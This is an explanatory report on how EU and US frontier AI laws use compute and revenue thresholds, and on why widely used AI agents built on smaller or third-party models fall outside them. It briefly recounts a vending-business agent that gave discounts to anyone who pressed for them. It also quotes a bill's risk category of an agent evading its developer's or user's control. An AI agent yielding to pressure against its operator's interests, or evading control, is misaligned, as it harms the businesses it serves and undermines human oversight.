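# Regulation of Widely Deployed AI Agents That Fall Below Frontier Thresholds

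## Frontier models, AI agents, and what "below the threshold" means

Frontier AI laws in the European Union, California and New York place safety duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These laws identify frontier models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, and California and New York also consider the developer's revenue. AI agents are software systems, built on a model, that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited human supervision. Many firms that build agents have never trained a frontier model, and some agents run on models too small for the frontier laws to cover. An agent may therefore read a company's mail, pay its invoices and change its code without any frontier duty applying to the agent itself.

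### Models, systems and agents

A model is a large set of trained numerical parameters that turns an input, such as text, into an output. A system is the working product built around it. Suppose a company puts a model behind a chat window. When a customer asks about an overdue invoice, the model produces a reply, and a person has to act on it. Now suppose the company connects the same model to a mailbox, a payment account and a terminal for running code, and adds a program that feeds the result of each action back to the model and requests the next one. When instructed to clear the overdue invoices, this second product searches the mail, matches each invoice to an order, runs a script to reconcile the ledger and pays the suppliers. The parameters are identical in both products. The added software, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, turns the chatbot into an agent.

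European law follows this division only in part. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) points out that the EU AI Act has no legal category for agents. The Act regulates AI systems and, separately, general-purpose models. When one firm builds an agent on another firm's model, both the agent and the model are regulated. The model's provider (the party that develops it and supplies it under its own name) is responsible for the model. The agent's provider and its deployer (the party that uses the system under its own authority) are responsible for the system.

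Researchers define "agent" differently, so any count of agents depends on the definition used. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes any AI system with tools that allow it to act, such as by running code or sending messages. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, uses stricter criteria. An agent had to manage at least three tool calls on its own, work from a general goal without step-by-step instructions, and have permission to change things on a computer.

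### Autonomy and capability

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its model's capability. A law aimed at the most capable models may therefore miss some of the most autonomous agents. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. To show that this is a design decision, it gives an example in which only the user's role changes, while the agent keeps the same model, tools, computer and request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

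| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent offers search terms, summaries or code |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the tasks in a shared plan, and the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the work, asking the user for direction and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for obstacles such as log-ins, or for sign-off on consequential steps |
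| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report; the user can read the logs and switch it off |

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) reach a similar position using a more detailed scheme. They score systems on autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), goal complexity and generality. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 out of 5 on autonomy and efficacy but only 2 on generality, because it only drives. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools scores 3 on generality and 2 on both autonomy and efficacy. They add that the scores of a single underlying model can vary hugely with the tools and environment a developer gives it.

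Data from actual use also suggest that an agent's autonomy does not depend on the model alone. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and it rose smoothly, without a jump at each new model release. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The evidence is limited because the figures come from one company's product, the user base was growing quickly, and the longest runs shortened somewhat after mid-January.

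Capability and autonomy are not completely separate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect better reasoning to raise autonomy, because an agent that can get around obstacles needs less help. A weak model left alone with a long and difficult task will mostly fail. But as Feng and colleagues note, a weak model can run unattended on simple, well-defined work. Much office work is like this, and a model below the frontier can still make harmful mistakes in it, such as paying the wrong supplier.

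Scales of autonomy also define high autonomy differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, treats fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation, while Staufer and colleagues place several products now on sale at level 5. These statements are compatible because full autonomy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale means performing all tasks without oversight, whereas level 5 in the table above means only that the user has no part in the task at hand.

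### What a threshold measures

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which a regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value, and whoever exceeds that value faces more scrutiny. For AI, the quantity is usually training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train the model. Training compute is measured in FLOPs, and one FLOP is one operation. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) likens measuring it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus.

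For an ordinary language model there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU's threshold for systemic-risk models, its category for the most capable general-purpose models, which carry extra duties, is 10^25 FLOP. The example model falls a little below that threshold and uses about one-sixteenth of the 10^26 FLOP set as the threshold in California and New York. Sexton, citing the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 by June 2025 and only a handful were thought to have passed 10^26.

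Compute is a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, the methods for calculating it are fairly settled, and data-centre operators may be able to check it. But it measures only what went into a model, without accounting for how people distribute and use it. It also becomes less useful as training methods become more efficient. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold, if lawmakers use one at all, works best as a first filter that is easy to apply.

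A revenue threshold applies to the company and is meant to spare young firms the cost of compliance, which it does well. But a firm's size is a poor guide to what its models can do. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small organisation with a hugely influential model, and warn that company-level tests can also cover large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

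A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a test. This is the most direct measure of the danger that concerns lawmakers, but nobody can apply it until the model exists, and experts do not yet agree on which tests are reliable. A threshold can also be based on impact, such as the number of people or businesses that rely on a model, but this is known only after release.

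### Why lawmakers split the field

The case for separate frontier laws rests on proportionality, the principle that duties should match the risk and the resources of whoever must carry them out. Bommasani and colleagues compare this approach to American banking law, which subjects banks with at least $250 billion in assets to closer supervision. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address catastrophes that cause mass deaths and injuries or roughly a billion dollars in damage. If only a few models could contribute to such a catastrophe, it makes sense to impose demanding duties on the few companies that train them and leave everyone else alone.

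Other laws deal with everyday harm, usually by regulating a particular use or act. Sexton's example is the federal Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to distribute intimate images without consent, whatever tool produced them. The EU's AI Act combines both approaches. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the Act began as a product-safety law that sorts systems by intended use, and how legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many fall outside its high-risk category, which carries most of the duties.

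Agents fit this division poorly. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending business. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock competently, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. At the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, a later version lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. No frontier law is aimed at losses this small, and rightly so. The same weakness in an agent with authority over a company's payments would be more serious, though still far short of catastrophe, and would have little to do with how much compute was used to train the model.

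### Four ways to be below

"Below the threshold" can describe four different situations, and the term sub-threshold agent covers all of them.

The agent's model may fall below the compute threshold. A builder can choose a small model, often an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. Harnesses such as the open-source OpenClaw make this easy because, as Sexton observes, they connect to both frontier and non-frontier models.

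A model can also be above the compute threshold while its developer is below the revenue threshold, in which case some or all of the duties in the American state laws do not apply. The EU has no equivalent revenue test for its systemic-risk category.

A third possibility is that the model is covered but the agent is not, because another firm built the agent. This is normal among the best-known products. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and most of their developers buy access to those models from the companies that make them. For example, HubSpot's Breeze agents run only on OpenAI's models. OpenAI has duties as a model developer, HubSpot supplies the platform, and the business customer fills in templates that determine what the agent does. The model's safeguards carry over to the agent, but a safety test of the model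 does not test the combination of tools, memory and permissions that HubSpot and its customer have put together, and neither HubSpot nor the customer can see all of that combination. Nine of the 30 products also let customers choose between model providers, so a change of settings could move an agent from a covered model to an uncovered one.

Finally, a developer may have judged that its model falls below a capability threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both publish policies that define levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each level. A model can exceed every compute threshold in force and still test below those levels, in which case the stronger safeguards do not apply. Feng and colleagues criticize how companies frame such tests, which often measure whether a system can complete a task entirely alone, such as earning its own revenue.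 An agent that fails alone but succeeds once a user clicks "approve" would be rated safer, although it poses about the same risk in practice.

These differences affect which remedies would work. A lower compute threshold would bring more small models under the law but would not change HubSpot's position.

### How widely agents are in use

The broadest recent figures come from McKinsey, a consultancy, which surveyed businesses online between 4 May and 8 June 2026. About two in ten respondents said their organisation had started scaling up AI agents, compared with 47% for chatbots, ITPro reports. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives lower shares within any one department, including 12% for IT, 11% for knowledge management and 3% for manufacturing. McKinsey received 1,719 responses from 97 countries, and 36% came from people at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual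 revenue. The results therefore overrepresent large firms, and they reflect what respondents reported about their employers rather than a count of agents in use.

Anthropic instead counted actions, using a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, published in February 2026. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Coding agents make many calls per job, so the sample overstates their share of all agents. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though Claude did the classifying and Anthropic could not see what its customers' systems did afterwards. A later Anthropic analysis estimated that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub showing coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

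None of these figures separates agents that run on covered models from those that don't. Anthropic's data covers only traffic to its own models, so it excludes agents running on small downloaded models. Staufer and colleagues selected products with large audiences or well-funded developers, and left out tools that companies build for internal use. Their finding that nearly all agents run on three model families may not hold for smaller, less visible agents, and nobody has published a reliable count of those.

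## How frontier laws decide which models and companies they cover

To tell whether a frontier law applies, a business that builds an agent has to look at the underlying model and the company that trained it. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all start from training compute, but the EU also lets a regulator add models below the compute threshold.

### General-purpose and systemic-risk models in the EU

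The EU AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two levels. Article 3 defines the lower level as models that show significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. This definition contains no number, so the European Commission supplied one in guidelines of July 2025. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. The Commission calls this figure indicative, so the facts about a particular model can override it. For example, the guidelines exclude a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech, because it does a single narrow job.

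Many models exceed this lower threshold. A model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, takes several times 10^23 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. Most language models that a business would consider for an agent are therefore general-purpose models under EU law, and their providers must provide some basic documentation.

The upper level of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 51 reserves it for models with high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as the leading models improve. The Act also sets a fixed threshold, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that threshold, or after learning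 that it will, so the duty can begin before training ends.

A provider can contest the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that the model, despite its compute, exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. An obvious candidate would be a model whose developer used a lot of compute inefficiently, leaving it much less capable than the leading models. The burden is on the provider, and the model stays in the category if the Commission finds the arguments poorly substantiated. The Commission may also change the compute figure through secondary legislation, without reopening the whole Act.

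### Designation under Annex XIII

Providers don't have to notify the Commission about models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must first conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider.

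Several of the criteria concern how the developer made the model: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute, which can be estimated from cost, time or energy use. Another is the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission also considers benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including how many tasks it can perform without further training, how well it adapts to new ones, how autonomous it is, and which tools it has access to. The remaining criteria concern the model's reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have access to it. The number of registered end-users also counts, but the Act sets no threshold for it.

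Annex XIII comes closer to covering agents than any other frontier coverage test in force because its criteria include autonomy, tools and users. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP runs a popular bookkeeping agent, and 12,000 European firms have accounts with the model's provider. The provider meets the presumption about reach, but that settles only one criterion. The Commission would still have to find that the model's capabilities or overall impact match those of the leading models, and a competent bookkeeping model may fall far short.

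The user criteria work poorly for open-weight models. A firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines need not register with anyone, so far more than 10,000 businesses could use a model that has no registered users. Designation also puts the extra duties on the model's supplier, even if another firm built the agent.

The Commission had announced no designation of this kind by the end of 2025. Its power to fine providers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which would include any designated model.

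### The tests in California, New York and Illinois

In July 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) described California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as bills with several overlapping features. Both are now law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds Illinois (SB 315) as a third state with enacted frontier legislation. New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. All three states now use the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million.

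SB 53 uses thresholds for both training compute and revenue. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (the American statutes' term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model) whose training used more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

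FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws use the revenue figure only to define a large frontier developer. A company with $80 million in revenue that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP is still a frontier developer and has some duties, such as publishing basic information about the model. It is exempt from the heavier duties, chiefly writing, publishing and following a safety framework. A company that trains nothing above 10^26 FLOP has no duties under these laws, even if it has $80 billion in revenue, and regardless of how many agents it sells.

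Under the state laws, a developer cannot exempt a model above the compute threshold by showing that the model is harmless, and no agency can extend coverage to a model below it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend updates, but the legislature would have to enact them. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3261, includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

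The same two figures appear in bills that failed. Utah's HB 286 covered developers training models above 10^26 operations and placed its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill passed a House committee without dissent and died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it.

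### Working out a model's training compute

Engineers estimate training compute with the rule of thumb C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the rough number of operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more.

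Many recent models are mixtures of experts. They hold several groups of parameters and use only some of them for any one token, so N counts the active parameters and not the much larger total. Mistral Large 4, from the French developer Mistral, has 49 billion active parameters. Each training token therefore takes:

6 × 49 × 10^9 ≈ 2.94 × 10^11 FLOP

Dividing each legal threshold by that number gives the amount of training text at which a model of this size would cross it.

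| Threshold | Training tokens needed with 49 billion active parameters |
|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (EU, general-purpose model) | about 340 billion |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU, presumed systemic risk) | about 34 trillion |
| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York, Illinois) | about 340 trillion |

In 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so a run of 34 trillion is well within ordinary practice. A model of this size could therefore fall above or below the EU's systemic-risk line, depending on how much text its developer used. A run of 340 trillion would be nearly ten times Alibaba's, so on this estimate a model of this size would almost certainly stay outside the American laws, although it is large enough to run demanding agents.

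Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of peak, reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. Developers can use either method under the Commission's guidelines.

### What else counts as training compute

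The formula covers the main training run, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers now do a good deal of work on a model after that run, and some before it. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts computation for any activity meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. SB 53 counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. In reinforcement learning, which developers rely on heavily to train models for work as agents, the model attempts tasks many times and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed.

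These additions can decide a close case. Training a model with 49 billion active parameters on 31 trillion tokens takes about 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP in the main run, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the developer used a model of the same size to write 10 trillion of those tokens, that adds about 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating text takes only 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, because the parameters aren't being updated. The total is then just over 10^25, and EU law presumes systemic risk. California's law does not mention synthetic data, so a developer could reasonably calculate a lower total there for the same model.

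None of the tests counts the computation a model uses to perform tasks, so using more of it does not change the legal status the model had when training ended. An agent that spends six hours on a task, trying several approaches and checking its own results, may use far more computation than a chatbot answering one question, and will often perform better as a result.

Many agent builders fine-tune a model they have downloaded or licensed from another company. Under the Commission's guidelines, a builder that does this becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP, that means about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than a typical business would use to adapt a model to its invoices. The American wording is less clear. SB 53 adds the compute from the original training run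 to whatever a developer applies to a "preceding foundation model", so on a literal reading, a firm that lightly fine-tunes a model already above 10^26 FLOP has a frontier model. It is open to argument whether that firm has "trained" the model in the sense the law intends.

### The bills before Congress

Congress has not enacted its own coverage test. The most fully specified proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It uses the states' figure of 10^26 operations but sorts companies differently. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a large frontier developer has gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending. Both sums include affiliates and cover the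 preceding 36 months. The bill's text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines the spending as any money that goes to AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation.

Adding a spending test changes which companies carry the heavier duties. Suppose a young laboratory has $200 million in annual revenue but has spent $2 billion of investors' money on AI over three years. If it trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, California treats it as an ordinary frontier developer, while the FRONTIER Act would place it in the large tier. An established firm with $600 million in annual revenue and $400 million of AI spending over three years would be in the large tier in California but not under the FRONTIER Act. The spending test therefore addresses Bommasani and colleagues' warning that company-level tests can catch large firms from other industries. Anthropic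 suggested a similar approach in July 2025, with cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

The spending test does not extend coverage to agents on smaller models, because every tier also requires meeting the 10^26 condition. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes things an agent might do, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, doing something without that oversight that would amount to theft or extortion if a person did it, or evading its developer's or user's control. But these count only if a frontier model materially contributes and a single incident causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. According to the July summary, a new Commerce Department official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule. The summary mentions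 no power to lower them. Without that power, the official could exempt developers as models become cheaper to train but could not bring new ones in.

The July text may be replaced. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unreleased. The July version would bar states from adding their own obligations on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, but leave them free to regulate how businesses deploy and use AI. The revision would reportedly let more protective state laws stand, so a state could keep a lower threshold than the federal one.

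Two rival proposals have appeared since. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a government licence before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the Commerce Secretary to block a release. Under both, the government's decision concerns a model, as it does in the FRONTIER Act. The paper gives no compute or revenue thresholds for MONITOR or SAFE, and those thresholds will determine whether either reaches beyond the handful of companies that the states already cover. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which could matter more for agents.

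An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, as FPF notes. A small laboratory with a very powerful model would therefore have had no duties under that draft, whereas the state laws give it a few. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would have the Commerce Department write regulations for "covered foundation models", according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The National Security Agency would then examine those models for dangerous cyber and weapons capabilities before release.

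Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act would regulate AI companies based on their value. A firm worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). This is the only proposal here that gives smaller companies a different supervisor instead of exempting them. But the framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a firm that builds agents on someone else's model would need a charter.

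Gottheimer and Lawler have also announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which focuses on AI agents. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop ways to discover and control agents. It would write guidelines for organisations on how to track agents, verify who built them, monitor what they do and decide whether a use is acceptable. The bill as described would cover many more agents than the FRONTIER Act, but it would require less of the people who run them, because NIST writes standards and does not police companies.

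The table sets out what each test examines. The FRONTIER Act's figures are those of July.

| Law or proposal | The model | The company | The deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Indicative level of 10^23 FLOP, plus the type of output | No test | No test |
| EU, systemic-risk model | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation | No test | Tools and user numbers count towards designation |
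| California, New York, Illinois | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | No test |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue and AI spending, in two tiers | No test |
| National AI Charter Act framework | No threshold | Every "AI company"; a $1 billion valuation decides who grants the charter | High-risk systems need federal approval |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | No threshold reported | No threshold reported | AI agents |

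Any of these proposals could change substantially before becoming law. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold majorities in both chambers and appear eager to use them. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), frontier safety bills have support in both parties, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain because Republicans still hold the White House.

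### Developers' own capability thresholds

The largest developers also set their own capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each kind of danger it tracks. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. Google DeepMind uses a similar scheme of "critical capability levels" and tests its models for signs that they are approaching one.

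Anthropic's release of two models on the same day in May 2025 shows what changes when a model falls below such a threshold. The company could not rule out that the larger model, Claude Opus 4, would meaningfully help someone trying to make a biological or similar weapon, so it added filters to block such help and stronger security against theft of the model's parameters. It judged that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need these stricter protections and released it under its ordinary standard, although customers could build agents on either model.

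How these policies classify a model does not affect whether a law covers it. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and to follow its own published framework. The company still chooses the thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would limit that choice by letting the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Developers outside these laws need not have any thresholds, and a company that builds an agent on a downloaded model may never test for dangerous capabilities.

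The result of such a test matters less than it may seem for most office agents. The extra protections on Opus 4 were meant to stop people from stealing the model or using it to make weapons. They did not limit which accounts an agent could pay from or require anyone to approve a transfer, so an agent built on Opus 4 could pay the wrong supplier just as one built on Sonnet 4 could.

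## How capable agents come to fall outside those laws

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that the computation used to train a model indicates what the model can do. The two are related, but only loosely, and developers now have several ways to get more ability out of the same training compute. Most of these are ordinary engineering techniques that developers adopt to save money, not to avoid regulation. An agent can also fall outside the laws without any technical change to a model, because the firm that builds the agent has not trained a model itself.

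### More efficient training

Better architectures, cleaner data and improved training methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates, from more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval implies that the same performance would take between 1.8 and 5.3 times less compute after a year. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, claims a gain within that range. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company puts the overall efficiency of Kimi K3, released in July 2026, at about 2.5 times that of K2, released a year earlier.

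At the central rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 FLOP in a little over two years. Across the confidence interval, that time ranges from 17 months to almost four years.

A newer model can fall below a fixed compute threshold and still be more capable than an older model above it. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, and Epoch estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter as much. EU law would presume systemic risk for a model with GPT-4's compute but not for K2.5, even though K2.5 is far more capable.

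The contrast with Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is larger still. Grok 4 scores 147, and Epoch estimates its training compute at 5 × 10^26, five times the American threshold, though it marks this figure as speculative. Six months later, K2.5 matched that score with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute. Ordinary efficiency gains alone cannot explain a gap this size. xAI used its compute poorly, Moonshot benefited from the other techniques described below, or, probably, both.

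### Distillation and compression

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher" model, so the student avoids much of the work of learning from raw text. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) compiled results from a range of experiments in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft researchers trained on answers from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. In another set of experiments, the best students matched conventionally trained models with 60% less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation reduces compute by up to about a factor of ten, but they acknowledge that the experiments weren't designed to measure this reduction. Most of the models were also small by current standards.

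The way these laws count training compute favours a student model trained on a teacher model's output. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active parameters, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, generates one trillion tokens of text. A student with 30 billion active parameters then trains on those tokens and 14 trillion others.

| Computation | FLOP | Does it count towards the student under EU law? |
|---|---|---|
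| Training the teacher | 5 × 10^25 | The Act does not say so |
| Writing one trillion tokens | 2 × 10^23 | Yes, as synthetic data |
| Training the student | 2.7 × 10^24 | Yes |

The student's total is about 2.9 × 10^24, less than a third of the EU threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos, who wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, found nothing in the Act about reusing one model to build another. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, says a company could exploit this omission by keeping the teacher out of the European market and selling only the student there. He adds that the plan might fail because the Act also allows models to be classified by benchmarks and other evidence of capability.

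California's law is harder to avoid through distillation if one company trains both models, because training a teacher with more than 10^26 FLOP makes the company a frontier developer even if the teacher is never sold. But a company that buys a rival's outputs and trains a student on them has not trained a model of that size. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, but the accusation remains unproven.

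Quantization and pruning shrink a model after training. Quantization stores each parameter with less precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory needed by three-quarters. At 4 bits, a model with 32 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes and fits on a good desktop computer. Pruning removes parameters that contribute little to the output. Neither technique lowers the compute used to train the original, so compressing a covered model does not bring it below a compute threshold. But an agent that once needed a rented server can then run on an office computer, where the developer cannot monitor it.

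### More computation for each task

A model can also perform better by doing more work on each task. It may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or the surrounding software may request many attempts and keep one that passes a test. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer makes up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

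On the lower estimate, a developer could train a model with 10^24 FLOP and, by using a lot of compute on each answer, get results like those of a model trained with 10^26. The laws count only training compute, so this model stays below every frontier threshold. The method works best when software can check the answer, for example by running tests on a program. It helps much less with judgements such as whether a supplier's explanation is honest.

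Cost used to limit this route, but open-weight models have become very cheap to run. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, a simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at advertised prices. With DeepSeek V4-Pro it cost $1.19, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. About 70 runs of V4-Pro cost as much as one Opus run. But running a model more times cannot give it a skill it lacks, and V4-Pro got less far into the attack than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

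Extra computation at the time of use also makes training compute harder for outsiders to estimate. When developers publish nothing, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores. It cannot do this for OpenAI's o1 and similar reasoning models, because a high score may come from training or from longer reasoning. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects a wider effect on enforcement, because regulators' ability to watch a handful of companies with enormous data centres becomes less useful if more firms can reach high capability by other means.

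### Scaffolds and tools

The scaffold, meaning the program around a model, can matter as much as the choice of model. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 real faults to repair in open-source software and changed only the scaffold. The model fixed 2.7% of the faults when the scaffold retrieved some relevant files and prompted the model for a single answer. It fixed 11% when it could act repeatedly through an ordinary command line. It fixed 18% when it had commands designed for a language model, including a file viewer that showed short passages and an editor that rejected changes with syntax errors. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and the effect on current models may be larger or smaller.

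Scaffolds can also combine several models. Harned describes an experiment in which researchers connected six openly available models so that each could draw on the others' answers. Together they beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on an automated test of chat quality, although none of the six had taken 10^26 FLOP to train. It is unclear how a compute test would treat such a combination, because each model has its own training compute total and the law contains no instruction to add them up.

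*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that improvements made after the main training run, including fine-tuning, tools and scaffolds, can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25, a range that includes the EU threshold. But writing a scaffold requires no training, so it adds nothing to the training compute counted toward that threshold.

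### Fine-tuning by another firm

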